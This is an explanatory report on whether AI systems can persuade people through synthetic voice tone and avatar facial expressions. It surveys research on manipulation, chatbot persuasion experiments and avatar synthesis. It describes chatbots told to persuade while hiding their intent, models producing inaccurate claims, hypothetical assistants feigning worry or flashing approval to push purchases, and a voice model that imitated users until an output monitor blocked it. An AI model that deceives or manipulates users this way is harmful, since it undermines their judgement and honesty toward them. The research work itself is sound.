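# AI persuasion through facial expressions and tone of voice: what models can do and how to measure it

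## What are micro-expressions and vocal cues, and when does using them become manipulation?

An AI system persuades through facial expressions and tone of voice when it uses them to change what a person believes, prefers or does. People raise and lower their pitch, pause, frown and nod as they talk, and their listeners respond to these signals, mostly without thinking about it. Some AI systems now speak with an adjustable synthetic voice, some appear as an avatar (an animated or photorealistic face or body), and some also take in the user's own voice and face through a microphone and camera. Here, a cue is any feature of a voice or face, apart from the words, that a listener or viewer may respond to. It is an open question how much cues add to the effect of the words alone.

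### Brief expressions and the sound of a voice

*Trimodal Context-Aware Micro-Expression Recognition in Real-World Conversations* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a micro-expression as an involuntary, low-intensity facial movement, usually shorter than 500 milliseconds, that appears when a person tries to conceal an emotion. For example, someone who unwraps a present she dislikes might wrinkle her nose for a fifth of a second before she smiles and thanks the giver. The paper draws 191 examples from videos of seven matches of Werewolf, a party game in which players hide their roles from one another.

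The half-second limit is a disputed convention. Matsumoto and Hwang (2018), in *Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent*, trace the idea of micro-expressions to two researchers who watched films of psychotherapy sessions frame by frame. They saw a patient's face go from smile to grimace and back within an eighth to a fifth of a second, a change they had missed at normal speed. Later books put the range at 0.04 to 0.2 seconds. Matsumoto and Hwang call that range arbitrary because nobody had measured how long concealed expressions last. They base their own limit on ordinary expressions, which last from about half a second to four seconds, and treat anything shorter than half a second as micro.

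How common micro-expressions are depends on the duration limit used to define them. In one experiment that Matsumoto and Hwang review, only 2% of all coded expressions counted as micro-expressions under the 0.2-second limit. *Catching a Liar Through Facial Expression of Fear* reports that, in videos of people lying, nearly a third of the instances of one fear-related movement lasted 0.2 seconds or less, and almost two thirds lasted under half a second.

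That movement, a sideways stretch of the lips, is number 20 in the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue that the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It breaks every facial expression down into numbered movements called action units. Action unit 12 is the raising of the corners of the mouth, as when someone says "cheese" for a photograph. The numbers describe only movement, so action unit 12 may accompany joy, politeness or embarrassment. Psychologists use the catalogue to code facial expressions, and animators use it to create them.

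For AI, the most important part of the definition is that micro-expressions are involuntary. Matsumoto and Hwang describe two brain systems, one for deliberate movement and one for spontaneous movement, that compete for control of the face. Micro-expressions appear while the two compete. They doubt that voluntary and involuntary expressions can be clearly separated, but they think the fastest ones are most likely involuntary, since conscious control is too slow to produce them. Software that draws a face doesn't have this limit. It can raise the lip corners for three frames of video because a program selected that movement, without any suppressed feeling, so a model can only imitate the look of a micro-expression.

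An avatar's micro-expressions are designed, so much of the research on whether micro-expressions expose human liars isn't relevant here. AI persuasion depends on what viewers notice and how they react. The imitation is misleading because a leaked feeling seems sincere when the person did not choose to show it, and a viewer who mistakes an avatar's flicker of delight for such a leak has drawn a false conclusion.

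The voice offers more opportunity for persuasion because it is present for as long as someone is speaking. Prosody is the pitch, loudness, speed, rhythm and pauses of speech. For example, "you're coming" is a statement when the pitch falls and a question when it rises. Timbre is the quality that makes two voices sound different at the same pitch and loudness, and it is a large part of how people recognise a sister on the phone from a single "hello".

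### Reading, choosing and producing a cue

Suppose an automated sales agent is on the phone with a customer who hesitates over the price. To use tone to overcome that hesitation, the system would have to infer doubt from the pause and the quieter voice, choose a cue, such as a slower, more reassuring delivery, and produce it while the customer is still hesitating. If it then listens for the effect and adjusts again, it is running an adaptive loop. Many systems could influence people without doing all of this. A company can use the same warm voice with every caller, without reading their reactions. A system can also choose cues without a plan. If developers train it on completed sales, training may favour whichever tones tend to precede a sale, even if nobody selected them.

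How builders handle sound partly determines which of these steps a system can carry out. In a chained design, one model transcribes the user's speech, a text model writes a reply, and a third model reads the reply aloud. Transcription discards accent and tone, so the text model receives the customer's words without the hesitation, unless the builders add a component that labels it. A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one of text, sound, images and video. OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card* describes an early example from 2024, a single neural network that processed all inputs and outputs and answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person. A speech-to-speech model of this kind can respond to the user's tone with a tone of its own, without an intermediate text step. A transcript of the conversation then omits both the vocal cue the model detected and the one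 it produced.

Developers can now buy either a chained pipeline or a single voice model. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for programmers, describes both, along with a newer option, GPT-Live. GPT-Live is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at once, so either side can interrupt. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, released in September 2026, the model can pass harder reasoning to other models that developers pair with it. Full-duplex speech allows cues that a turn-taking system cannot give, such as a murmur of agreement while the user is in the middle of a sentence.

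### Three senses of "subtle"

People who worry about facial and vocal cues tend to call them subtle, and the word covers three different situations. A cue may be so brief or faint that nobody consciously sees or hears it. Or a person may notice the cue but not recognise it as an influence, like a caller who notices the agent's pleasant voice but thinks she bought because of the price. Or she may recognise the influence and give way to it anyway, as cinema audiences do when they are moved by music they know is meant to move them.

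Chartrand (2005), in *The Role of Conscious Awareness in Consumer Behavior*, urged researchers to specify what consumers are unaware of: the feature that sets off an automatic process, the process itself, or its outcome. The advice still applies because disciplines use "unaware" differently, so an effect "outside awareness" can mean different things in two studies. According to *Smelly primes*, an article on smells as hidden influences, cognitive psychologists tend to reserve "unaware" for stimuli below the threshold of perception, while some social psychologists require only that people do not know how a stimulus has affected them.

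Evidence from one laboratory task undercuts the popular idea that someone can manipulate people's behaviour with facial expressions they don't consciously see. In *Emotional priming depends on the degree of conscious experience* (Lohse and Overgaard, 2019), viewers rated how clearly they saw emotional faces, instead of answering only yes or no. The more clearly they saw a face, the more it affected their later responses, and faces they reported as unseen had no effect. The task did not measure persuasion.

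Viewers may still notice that a face moved even when an expression is too brief for them to name. The commentary *Electrophysiological Evidence Reveals Differences between the Recognition of Microexpressions and Macroexpressions* puts the threshold for reliably labeling an expression at about 200 milliseconds. Context also affects how well viewers recognize brief expressions. In *Emotional Context Influences Micro-Expression Recognition*, participants saw expressions for 40, 60 or 80 milliseconds and chose between anger, happiness and neutral. They were worse at spotting anger when the context was negative than when it was neutral or positive.

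People can't report influence they fail to recognise, so researchers have to detect it by comparing groups. In a same-words design, every group gets identical words and only the voice or face differs. A company can make a similar comparison in a live product by giving a holdout group of randomly chosen users a plain version without the feature under study. To test for influence that people recognise but still yield to, researchers can tell them about the cue and check whether the effect persists. If it does, a label such as "this voice adapts to your mood" would inform users but not protect them from the effect.

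### Where persuasion turns into manipulation

Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of giving reasons the person can weigh. Most writers accept something close to this, but they have trouble making it exact enough to classify particular cases.

The most widely useful attempt for AI comes from El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, most of them at Google DeepMind. They treat persuasion as an umbrella term, with rational persuasion and manipulation beneath it. An AI output is manipulative, on their definition, if it meets three conditions:

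1. It is likely to convince users to shape, reinforce or change their behaviours, beliefs or preferences.
2. It works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the user's decision-making.

Rational persuasion shares the first condition but works through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. El-Sayed and colleagues also borrow a distinction between reason-bypassing influence, which operates beyond conscious awareness, and reason-countering influence, which stirs an emotion or desire that the person feels and that runs against their considered judgement. A smile that the viewer doesn't consciously notice would be reason-bypassing if it had any effect, while a frightened tone that the listener hears and gives in to would be reason-countering. El-Sayed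 and colleagues wrote about text but expect parts of their scheme to apply to voice and synthetic images. They concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice, since a fitness coach might cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client in the same session. Such mixtures are routine in speech because people always hear spoken reasons in some tone of voice.

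Later documents define manipulation slightly differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) builds on El-Sayed and colleagues but requires that the influence "deliberately" circumvent or depreciate the target's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. The first definition might not cover a tone of voice that a model picked up by accident in training, and the second excludes any influence that the listener recognises.

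Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that influence doesn't have to be hidden to be manipulative. For example, an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies manipulates even buyers who know why the smell is there. Defining manipulation as hidden influence also puts the burden on victims to learn to spot it. Klenk also rejects defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, because charm can be manipulative without bypassing reason, and honest testimony from a credible source isn't manipulative even though people accept it without conscious reasoning.

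Klenk instead defines manipulation in terms of indifference, as influence that aims to be effective but whose method was not chosen to reveal reasons to the other person. This definition suits software well, because a method can have a function without anyone intending harm. To check for manipulation, Klenk suggests comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. For a voice, that means comparing the tone that best sells with the tone that best informs. Klenk acknowledges that it is unclear what counts as revealing reasons, and that on a strict reading every generative system might be manipulative.

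Any of these tests can also misclassify ordinary speech as manipulation. A person cannot talk without prosody, and even a monotone conveys something, usually boredom or hostility. Emotion also often belongs in a good decision. A doctor who described a dangerous symptom in an unconcerned tone would inform the patient less well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) lists several influences that work by non-rational means but do not look manipulative, including graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. So an expressive voice isn't necessarily manipulative, even when its expressiveness helps it persuade.

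A synthetic voice must have some tone, but that does not justify choosing one for its power to override a customer's doubts. The same entry makes a parallel argument in its discussion of nudges. Passengers on a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into one another, yet a man on his way to a job interview may not use this as an excuse to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

### Three cases

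A health service's assistant that reads out true facts about a vaccine in a warm voice is using rational persuasion, as El-Sayed and colleagues define it. The warmth may earn a little more trust, but the listener can still weigh the facts. On Klenk's account, it also matters why the service chose that voice. If patients listen longer and remember more, the warmth helps to reveal reasons. If the service kept the voice only because uptake rose in trials, regardless of what patients understood, it was indifferent to whether the voice revealed reasons. Nobody could tell these cases apart from a recording of the call. Warmth is harder to excuse on either account if it appears just as the list of side effects begins, to keep patients from dwelling on them.

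A shopping assistant might feign worry to hurry a purchase, speaking faster as it mentions that stock is low. If there is plenty of stock, the accounts agree that this is manipulation. The assistant misrepresents the situation, exploits the common tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and does so because it increases sales. If stock really is running out, the urgency matches the facts and is closer to ordinary emphasis, even if the model feels no worry, just as an audiobook narrator can convey terror without feeling it. Feigned worry becomes objectionable when the listener relies on it, for instance by taking it as a sign that the assistant is on her side.

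The last case is an avatar that flashes a look of approval for 100 milliseconds whenever the user leans towards the expensive option. If this worked without the user noticing, it would be a very clear example of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says much the same of subliminal advertising, but adds that popular accounts wildly exaggerate its power. The definitions disagree about a flash that has no effect. It is not manipulative for El-Sayed and colleagues, who require that an output be likely to convince. It could still count as manipulative under Klenk's test, which looks at why the method was chosen, because an expression too quick to read is a poor way of giving anyone reasons. Lohse and Overgaard's result suggests that the flash would fail if users did not see it. A more plausible danger is a slower expression, lasting perhaps 400 milliseconds, which the user sees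 and takes for spontaneous approval.

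## How persuasive is AI when it has only words?

In experiments, a text-only chatbot can shift people's political opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale in roughly ten minutes. This is the baseline for judging any effect of facial expressions or tone of voice.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments, with 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models that argued for an assigned position, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Compared with the control group, the models moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. The most persuasive combination of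 model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points overall and 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed.

Part of this effect came from the back-and-forth. A single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people almost three points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear benefit from interaction, but with far fewer participants. A month after the GPT-4o conversations, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

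Opinions about candidates moved less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to chat with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. According to Vargiu and Nai's summary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), three rounds of messages with more than 2,300 Americans raised support for the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that increase lasted a month. On a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, where opinions were presumably less settled, the shift reached double digits. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

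### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included random online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

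Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the random workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, the canvassers by 6.9, the tournament winners by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters and 8.2 points more than the random workers. Of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments, none was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

To try to close the gap, the researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, the debaters wrote longer messages with more facts, but they were not significantly more persuasive.

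Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies worked better. Normally it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

This result matters for voice because speech also limits how much a system can convey. A 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say aloud, and a listener can't skim it. Speech is still much faster than 50 words every minute and a half, so a talking system would fall between the two versions of the AI. It might lose some of text's advantage, and its tone would have to make up that loss before voice could be more persuasive than text.

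Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limit their conclusions to text. They note that people may be more or less persuasive in audio, on video or face to face, where rapport and standing may matter more. They also cite earlier research that found political messages only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

### Why large amounts of information persuade

In the *Science* experiments, the researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to moral values and simply being as persuasive as possible. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the models were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of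 the variation in persuasiveness across all their conditions.

The contest with experts supports the same conclusion. Slowing the AI cut its claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

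It isn't clear why the number of claims matters. Each claim might persuade people a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. If the last explanation is right, even a chat full of facts persuades partly through a mental shortcut, which El-Sayed and colleagues associate with manipulation.

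Models also become less accurate when they give more information. In the *Science* experiments, 81% of all claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, 30% of claims were inaccurate.

False claims don't seem to be what persuades people, though. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose staff worked on the experiments, suggests that models may run out of reliable facts and fall back on weaker material. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling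 than truth." Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. In the contest with experts, whether they thought their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added little to their persuasive effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave models people's starting opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions also their age, gender, politics and other details. This increased the effect by 0.43 points, from a base of 8.5. Earlier, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had found that tailored messages from GPT-4 were no more persuasive than generic ones. These results give some reason to doubt that a system would gain much by adapting to a user's voice or face, but the evidence is weak because a profile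 written before a conversation can't show when someone starts to hesitate during it.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the idea that AI persuades people by giving them information. In two experiments with 19,145 people, newer models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, but telling the models to use information gave no overall advantage. In the second experiment, the instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive and cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. The tactic most closely associated with persuasion was urging people to act, for example by calling a representative. Chen and colleagues warn that this tactic may not have caused the persuasion, because a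 model might suggest action only once someone seems receptive.

Telling a model to use information only indirectly varies how much information people receive, and models respond to the instruction differently. Slowing the AI down is a more direct test, but it changed the length and timing of messages as well as the number of claims. The evidence still suggests that AI is better than people at changing opinions mainly because of the information it provides, but it doesn't establish that adding facts will make every model more persuasive.

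### Getting people to act

Persuading people to do something may work differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. A model tried to persuade each participant to sign a real petition, on topics such as nuclear war, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive campaign updates. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

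The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Of eight strategies, giving facts about the issue changed opinions most but gained the fewest signatures, an increase of 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act gained 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies gained 23.7. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. One experiment had only 15 conditions and the other had eight, so a modest link between changing opinions and changing behaviour could have gone undetected.

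AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. In the contest with experts, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and AI by about 21 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

If facts matter less for actions than for opinions, an encouraging voice or a sympathetic face may have more room to influence what people do. Still, all eight petition strategies worked, and the best beat the worst by only 7.5 points. Getting people into the conversation mattered more than the choice of strategy, and it could also matter more than tone.

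### What happens when AI hides its intent

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether AI can persuade shoppers without their noticing. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, and others talked to a chatbot.

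| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed and correctly identified promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

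The last column is an average accuracy score, where anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Replacing search with a chat window made little difference by itself, but instructing the model to persuade almost tripled sponsored choices compared with search. The warning and labels did not reduce those choices significantly.

Hiding the chatbot's intent to persuade made it harder to detect but reduced its influence by about 20 percentage points. The transcripts suggest this was because the chatbot, when told to be subtle, wrote less about sponsored books, tied them less to the reader's tastes and added fewer caveats to their rivals. Measured differences in its writing accounted for more than 90% of the drop. The open and hidden versions ran a few weeks apart with separate groups, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment, though the gap is large.

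In text, the techniques that made the chatbot persuasive also revealed that it was trying to persuade. Vocal cues might avoid this trade-off. A voice could sound slightly more enthusiastic about the sponsored book while describing every book in equally balanced words, and a transcript would show nothing unusual. Salvi and colleagues did not test this, so their result can't show whether such a voice would influence anyone.

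### Do these effects appear in the real world?

Nearly all of these experiments paid people to talk to a chatbot about a topic the researchers chose. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* cites a blog post by a writer named Stafford for the point that people can also refuse to engage. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own results, since outside a survey few people may want long, demanding political discussions with a machine.

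The best test so far supports the sceptics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After a month, they randomly assigned some users to a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Another group used the normal assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. In a yes-or-no vote, these shifts would be 1 and 21 percentage points.

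After five weeks, only a third of the users in the covert group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. Even then, 40% never saw one. But lack of exposure can't explain the whole difference, because if the entire effect came from the 60% who saw a mention, it would still be only about 0.06 standard deviations among them. A passing remark seems much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject.

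An earlier test in the same project weakens the sceptics' case. Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the assistant, which they had instructed to present it favourably to some users and even-handedly to others. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slanted assistant can therefore influence people when they discuss the topic it is slanted on. Few people bring up basic income, but shoppers routinely ask for recommendations, so the small political effect may be a poor guide to the effect on sales.

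How long the effects last is also disputed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A shift of about two points from one short chat could matter in a close election if enough people had such chats, though sceptics can point to how much of the effect had faded. AI is also somewhat cheaper. Simon cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

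The dispute suggests that voices and faces could influence people in a way that a single-conversation experiment would miss. If a pleasant voice made people talk to an assistant more often, or stay on a subject longer, it could increase the assistant's influence without making any argument more convincing. Velez and colleagues built an assistant with a hands-free voice mode but did not randomly assign people to use it, so their experiment did not test this possibility.

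## What subtle signals can a model produce in its own voice and face?

AI systems can now control their tone of voice well and make broad facial expressions that people recognise. There is much less evidence that a live avatar can produce convincing micro-expressions, which are too quick to notice. People worry most about these cues, but they are the ones current systems are least able to produce.

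### How a model sets its tone

A digital recording of speech contains tens of thousands of measurements a second, so speech models usually work with a compressed version. In many models, a program called a codec cuts the sound into slices of a few hundredths of a second and replaces each slice with codes, called tokens, from a fixed list. The model then predicts the next token much as a text model predicts the next word. Other models use continuous acoustic features, which describe each slice with a list of numbers and keep gradations that a fixed list might lose. *Wan-Streamer v0.1* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Alibaba that generates speech and video together using continuous features. The model starts from random noise and refines it into features for the next 160 milliseconds.

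Both kinds of compression keep the words and how they were said, so the model sets the pitch, pace and pauses as it generates the words.

Developers can steer a model's tone of voice with an instruction. Older systems relied on emotion labels such as "sad", which people assigned by hand or software inferred from the text. *V-CASS* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2025) describes newer models that follow instructions in ordinary language. These models train on recordings paired with descriptions, from which they learn the pitch, speed and loudness that tend to go with a phrase like "calm and unhurried". The instruction narrows the range of possible deliveries but doesn't fix one, so the same sentence may sound slightly different each time.

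A model can also base its manner of speaking on a reference clip, which is a few seconds of recorded speech. The new speech it produces can imitate the speaker's energy and rhythm as well as the sound of the voice.

### Copying a voice

Voice cloning uses a reference clip to make a model speak new words in a particular person's voice. Typically, one part of the system turns the clip into a compact description of the speaker, and another part turns text into speech that fits the description. During training, the system has to reproduce many different sentences by the same person. The words change between sentences while the timbre stays much the same, so the description comes to hold mainly timbre and the text supplies the words. But the description can also include accent and habitual pace, which stay fairly constant across a person's sentences, and a clip recorded in a gloomy mood may make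 the clone sound somewhat gloomy.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to speak in the voice of a sample included in its instructions, and allowed only preset voices that it had created with actors. In rare cases during testing in 2024, the model imitated the user's voice without being asked. A plausible reason is that the model's input also contained a sample of the user's voice. OpenAI added a separate program that compares the output with the chosen preset while the model is speaking and blocks it if the two don't match. In the company's internal tests, the program caught every meaningful deviation from the preset.

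That safeguard checks whose voice is speaking. It isn't designed to detect a change of mood within an approved voice. Changing mood would be more useful for persuasion than changing voices, unless people turn out to be easily swayed by voices like their own.

### How an avatar's face moves

Many avatars get their facial expressions from their own voice. Salehi, Amouei Sheshkal and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Integration Challenges in Emotionally Expressive Child Avatars for Training Applications*, built child avatars for training people who interview children about abuse. Nvidia software analysed each avatar's synthetic speech for signs of emotions such as joy or sadness and turned them into facial movements in real time, using action units or similar controls. Changing the tone of voice therefore also changes the face.

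Salehi and colleagues showed clips of the avatars to 70 people, half of them without sound. People could recognise sadness and joy from the face, but they were much worse at recognising anger without the voice. The faces also seemed more realistic without sound, apparently because the young adult voices did not suit the children's faces. The researchers had to use the software's "exaggerated" setting because the ordinary settings often produced movements too subtle for viewers to perceive reliably in a short clip.

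A much cruder face can also be added to an existing voice. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) presents Deskmate, a program that moves an avatar's mouth and changes its expression according to simple features of a voice, such as loudness. It worked with both ChatGPT and Grok, using only the sound those services were already playing. Deskmate does not transcribe the words, so its expressions can't respond to their meaning. The company that supplies the voice may therefore have no control over the face users see with it.

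Other systems let developers specify the facial movements. *Talking Head Generation via AU-Guided Landmark Prediction* (2025) describes a system that takes speech and intensity values for 18 action units, predicts the positions of points on the face, and then generates video to match. To show happiness, for instance, a developer might raise the cheeks (action unit 6) and the lip corners (action unit 12).

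Numerical control does not guarantee a natural result. *A Novel FACS-Aligned Anatomical Text Description Paradigm for Fine-Grained Facial Behavior Synthesis* (2026) argues that existing methods, including those based on action-unit labels, miss subtle variations in expression, and proposes written descriptions of the movements instead. Strong action-unit settings also caused a visible flaw in one test for *Toward individual-level calibration in affect recognition with perceptual adjustment queries* (2026), leaving a black vertical line across the teeth.

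Many recent systems replace the numbered action units with expression codes that a model has learned from video. *AVTR-1* (Kravtsov, Ziganshin et al., 2026) describes an avatar whose every frame comes from 42 numbers. Three rotate the head, and the other 39 move the brows, eyes and mouth. The system copies the rest of the face unchanged from a still portrait. Such an avatar could smile or frown, but it would probably struggle to wrinkle its nose in dislike.

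### Imitating a micro-expression

Researchers mostly generate synthetic micro-expressions to train recognition software, because it is hard to collect enough labelled examples. Ordinary face-animation models are poorly suited to generating them because they learn from large, sustained expressions and may treat very faint movements as noise.

Jammal and Sharf (2026), in *MEGMAG*, get around this by temporarily enlarging the movement. They start with a video of a real person's micro-expression. One network enlarges the movement, an existing animation model copies the enlarged version onto a photograph of someone else, and another network shrinks it back to a realistic size. The resizing networks learn to scale movements up or down by a factor of up to 16.

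Jammal and Sharf tested the clips with a recognition program trained on real micro-expressions. It correctly sorted 52.8% of the best version's clips into positive, negative or surprised, compared with 45.2% for the same animation model without the resizing. Some categories were more common than others, which can inflate this kind of score. The program's accuracy averaged equally over the three categories was 43.4%, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing.

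The program was worse at finding the synthetic expressions in long videos. Its best F1 score, which falls with both missed expressions and false alarms, was 0.13 out of 1. Jammal and Sharf don't report the same program's scores on the original human clips, so some of the failures may be due to the program itself. They also didn't ask people to watch the videos, so it's unknown whether viewers would notice the expressions or find them sincere.

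MEGMAG needs a recording of the micro-expression it reproduces. It does not select an expression, such as a flash of doubt, to suit a moment in a conversation. A live avatar would have to make that selection and also render the expression in time.

### How quickly live avatars respond

Wan-Streamer is the fastest complete system described here. A single model takes in the user's words, voice and video and generates its own speech and face together. It responds in about 200 milliseconds, and Huang and colleagues allow another 350 for the network, for a total of about 550. The same team's *Wan-Streamer v0.2* (2026) raised the resolution from 192×336 pixels to 640×368 without adding delay, by spreading video generation over several processors.

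AVTR-1 instead adds a face to a separate voice agent, and much of its delay comes from working in batches. It draws five frames at a time, or 200 milliseconds of video. New speech may wait up to 200 milliseconds for the next batch to begin. The model then uses that speech as a preview for another 200 milliseconds, because moving the mouth properly depends on which sounds come next. The software also requests each batch 100 milliseconds before it is due on screen. With some padding, the avatar adds between 305 and 705 milliseconds to a reply. In short tests with two commercial voice agents, Kravtsov and colleagues measured averages of 390 and 454 milliseconds.

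The voice agent usually adds more delay than the avatar. Kravtsov and colleagues, using published figures for the other stages, estimate that the avatar replies 1,757 milliseconds after the user stops speaking, with the voice agent accounting for 1,090 of those. This total is more than three times Wan-Streamer's figure, though the two estimates make different assumptions about the network.

These delays concern spoken replies, but an avatar can nod or smile while the user is still talking. In AVTR-1, the user's voice goes straight to the animation model without waiting for the voice agent. Speech-only systems have also sped up. *D2* (2026) describes a full-duplex model that works in steps as short as 80 to 100 milliseconds and can speak or stay silent at each step, though step length is not the same as the full delay a user experiences.

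A system's speed is a poor guide to how expressive it is. *UUBench* (2026) compared nine live avatar systems on the same 216 inputs, and all nine received higher ratings for human-like speech than for human-like visible behaviour. The four open-source systems scored about 1.92 for speech but between −1.24 and −0.30 for visible behaviour. The highest score for visible behaviour was 1.94, so a convincing face is possible, but quality varies far more between the systems' faces than between their voices.

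A listening avatar might also look attentive just by nodding at random. To test this, Kravtsov and colleagues predicted each listener's movements from the listener's own earlier behaviour and the other person's movements, then checked whether adding the other person's speech improved the prediction. It did for recordings of human listeners and for three avatar systems that receive both sides of a conversation, but not for four systems that receive only the avatar's own speech, or when the researchers paired listeners with the wrong speakers. The three systems' movements therefore contain some information about what the other person is saying. The test can't show whether the movements are appropriate or whether anyone would find them sympathetic.

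### What happens to an expression that lasts two frames

AVTR-1 and Wan-Streamer both produce 25 frames a second, so each frame is on screen for 40 milliseconds. An expression that lasts 200 milliseconds fills five frames, which is enough for the corners of the mouth to rise, reach a peak and fall again. An 80-millisecond expression fills only two, so the avatar can show little more than the peak, and the face seems to jump. The long videos that Jammal and Sharf used run at 200 frames a second, which gives 16 images of an 80-millisecond expression.

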